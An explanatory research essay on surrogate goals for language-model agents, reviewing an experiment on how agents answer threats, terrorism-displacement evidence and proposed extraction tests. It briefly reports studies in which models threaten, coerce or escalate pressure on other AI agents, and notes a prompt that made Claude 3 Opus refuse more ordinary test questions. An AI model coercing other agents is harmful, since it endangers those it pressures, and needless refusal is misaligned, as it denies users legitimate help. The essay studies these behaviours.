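Twenty answers are a small sample, so two identical agents would usually seem to differ. If both gave in 60% of the time, the squared difference between their observed rates would average 0.024, equivalent to a gap of about 15 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise. The corrected score is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is small.

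| Method | Match between surrogate and original threats | Effect on answers to original threats | Change in behaviour when money may burn but nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | much worse than the others | large | just over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model may not reason first |
| Fine-tuning | best | none detectable | about 9 points |
| Detect, translate, respond | close second | none detectable | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

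The third column matters because Bob chooses between the two threats after Alice has changed her agent. If the change also altered how the agent responds to original threats, Bob would not be indifferent just because the agent now responds to surrogate threats as it used to respond to original ones.

Fine-tuning's narrow first place is weak evidence that it works best. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and when they used that model as an untrained translator, it refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were left. There is stronger evidence that the prompt works poorly, since it came last with every model.

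The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios, 950 about accidents and 266 about people who burn money on purpose, often as performance art. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable in most circumstances. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. Fine-tuning and the step-by-step procedure had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the step-by-step procedure overall, since it also interfered least in the scenarios without threats.

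#### What a small error means for the threatener

Even when the difference is only 3 points, its direction determines which threat Bob makes. If Alice's agent gives in to 57% of sphere threats and 60% of death threats, a sphere threat is worth 48.4 to him, the same as when he was only 95% sure of her surrogate goal, so he threatens her life. If the agent instead gives in to 63% of sphere threats, a sphere threat is worth 55.6 and he threatens the sphere.

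Squaring the difference gives both agents the same score. A designer who can't match the two rates exactly should therefore aim to give in slightly more often to surrogate threats, and should look at the signed difference as well as the squared one. Averaging can also hide a large mismatch in a single scenario. An agent that matched perfectly in 100 of 101 scenarios and was 32 percentage points off in the other would still score 0.001.

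#### What the design takes for granted

The scenarios assign both threats the same monetary cost, and no threatener takes part, so the experiment can't show whether a real threatener would find them equally costly. It tests whether q_S equals q_O, which is the target's half of the condition, but not whether anyone would then choose to threaten the surrogate.

The target also has only two possible answers. A business threatened with hostile advertising might respond with a positive campaign of its own, but Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The threateners don't argue back, either. The dataset has an option in which the threatener explains why the target should care about burned money, but the published results don't use it. An agent could therefore respond the same way to both kinds of threat in these scenarios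 and still be easier to talk into giving in to one kind than the other.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and translating threats, which are fairly simple reading tasks. It is harder to guess whether they would follow the single prompt better, because that requires applying an unfamiliar idea from game theory. DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that the models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of context. If so, there is still a case for a procedure that doesn't require the responding model to understand surrogate goals.

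The follow-up work has focused on other questions. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have begun to test whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and are building a benchmark of how well models understand these improvements. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out next steps for the tests of commitments. An agent could do well on both evaluations and still respond differently to threats against its surrogate goal than to threats against its original values.

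Other researchers have studied models as threateners. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one model tries to get another's approval, and the share of coercion transcripts that contain conditional threats ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the model. *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* puts a model in charge of another AI and records how far it escalates on a nine-step scale of pressure without being told to. These experiments measure how hard a model pushes, not which of two goals it would threaten. They suggest that there may be no typical AI threatener to design for.

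### Do human attackers switch?

The best evidence on the threatener's half of the condition comes from research on terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, which made hijacking much harder but other ways of taking hostages no harder. An early study by William Landes (1978) found far fewer hijackings in the three years after the detectors were installed.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other attacks. They evaluated six policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the past numbers of all types, so it can detect connections between types. They combined this with intervention analysis, which tests whether the numbers shift when a policy begins.

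*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages in a building. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from the University of Alabama, where Enders worked, describes the shift to kidnappings and other logistically complex attacks as one for one.

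Later summaries support the direction of the effect more than its size. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates measures against crime, reports a meta-analysis in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 additional attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The analysis found no statistically significant effect on hijackings and other attacks combined. That result is consistent with attackers switching to other kinds of attack, but the data may also have been too noisy to show a change in the total. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure, and concluded only that airport security "may" displace attacks.

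#### How far the analogy holds

Hijackers and kidnappers usually want something in exchange for their hostages, so they resemble Bob more than bombers do. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of the field, says that defensive measures are meant to raise the cost of an attack or reduce its chance of success. In our notation, the first changes c and the second changes q, and a metal detector plausibly changes both. The evidence therefore supports the assumption behind the comparison, that people who use threats compare their options and switch when one gets worse.

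The airport data are much less informative about small differences. Metal detectors made hijacking drastically harder, whereas a surrogate that reduces Bob's loss from 40 to 39 is worth only an extra 0.2 to him. The data don't show whether attackers would notice such a small advantage, or what they would do at an exact tie. The data also count attacks rather than attackers' decisions. Hijackers may have turned to kidnapping, or some groups may have given up while others became more active.

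The new targets were also ones that everybody already cared about. A kidnapper can assume that a government minds losing its ambassador, whereas Bob has to work out whether the agent he threatens really cares about platinum. No government offered terrorists a harmless substitute, so the studies don't show whether terrorists would have accepted one.

Attackers who leave one target may also move to something worse. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but the harm to people was greater. Alice has the same problem if she protects only part of what she values. Suppose she gives in to only 55% of threats against her life, which makes such a threat worth 46 to Bob. He is 95% sure that she dreads the sphere, which makes a sphere threat worth 48.4, so he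 prefers it to threatening her life. But if a threat to burn down her firm is worth 50, he will make that threat instead. A threat against the surrogate goal therefore has to be worth more to the attacker than any available threat against the original values, including those the designer did not consider.

Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack are complements, which rise and fall together. For example, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. If surrogate threats are complements of original ones, perhaps because the money from one pays for the next, a successful surrogate goal could lead to more original threats. The models of the threatener's choice used so far don't include this effect because they treat each threat as a separate decision.

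Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that metal detectors shifted hostage-taking but that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. They point out that governments have incentives to renege on their joint efforts. This is relevant to whether threateners believe what targets promise, because a surrogate goal that its owner can quietly override is closer to a treaty than to a metal detector, which works even if the government later changes its mind.

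### Measuring what attackers can extract

When the target has more than two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest their extraction test, which measures how much other agents can get from the target with each kind of threat. They don't give a procedure, but the simplest would be to let attacking agents use only original threats in half of the games and only surrogate threats in the other half, then compare the average amounts they get.

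Letting the attackers choose their own demands would reveal differences that a fixed list of scenarios misses. Suppose an agent minds the surrogate harm half as much as the original harm, and gives in 60% of the time whenever the simple rule favours conceding. If the demand is fixed at 100, attackers take an average of 60 with either threat. If they can raise their demands, they can take an average of just under 300 by threatening the original values, but just under 150 by threatening the surrogate goal. Attackers could also try different arguments and tones, which the April experiment held fixed.

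Even if attackers took the same amount with either threat, that would not show they were indifferent, because one threat may cost more to carry out. If the sphere costs Bob 80, he extracts 60 with either threat but still prefers the death threat. The researchers would therefore have to subtract the cost of carrying out refused threats from what the attackers took, and add anything the attackers gain from the harm itself.

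A third set of games could let the attackers choose which goal to threaten. This would directly test the threatener's half of the condition, including what attackers do when threatening either goal would serve them equally well. The attackers could be language models or people playing for real money, as long as they lost something whenever they carried out a threat.

Such a test would need many more games to compare attackers' takings from each kind of threat than to observe which kind they choose. Researchers would need about 4,200 threats of each kind to distinguish an agent that gives in 60% of the time from one that gives in 57% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. In the April experiment, each model tested in full gave about 2,000 answers per kind of threat. With the same error risks, about 200 free choices would be enough to distinguish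 attackers who pick the surrogate 60% of the time from attackers who pick it 50% of the time.
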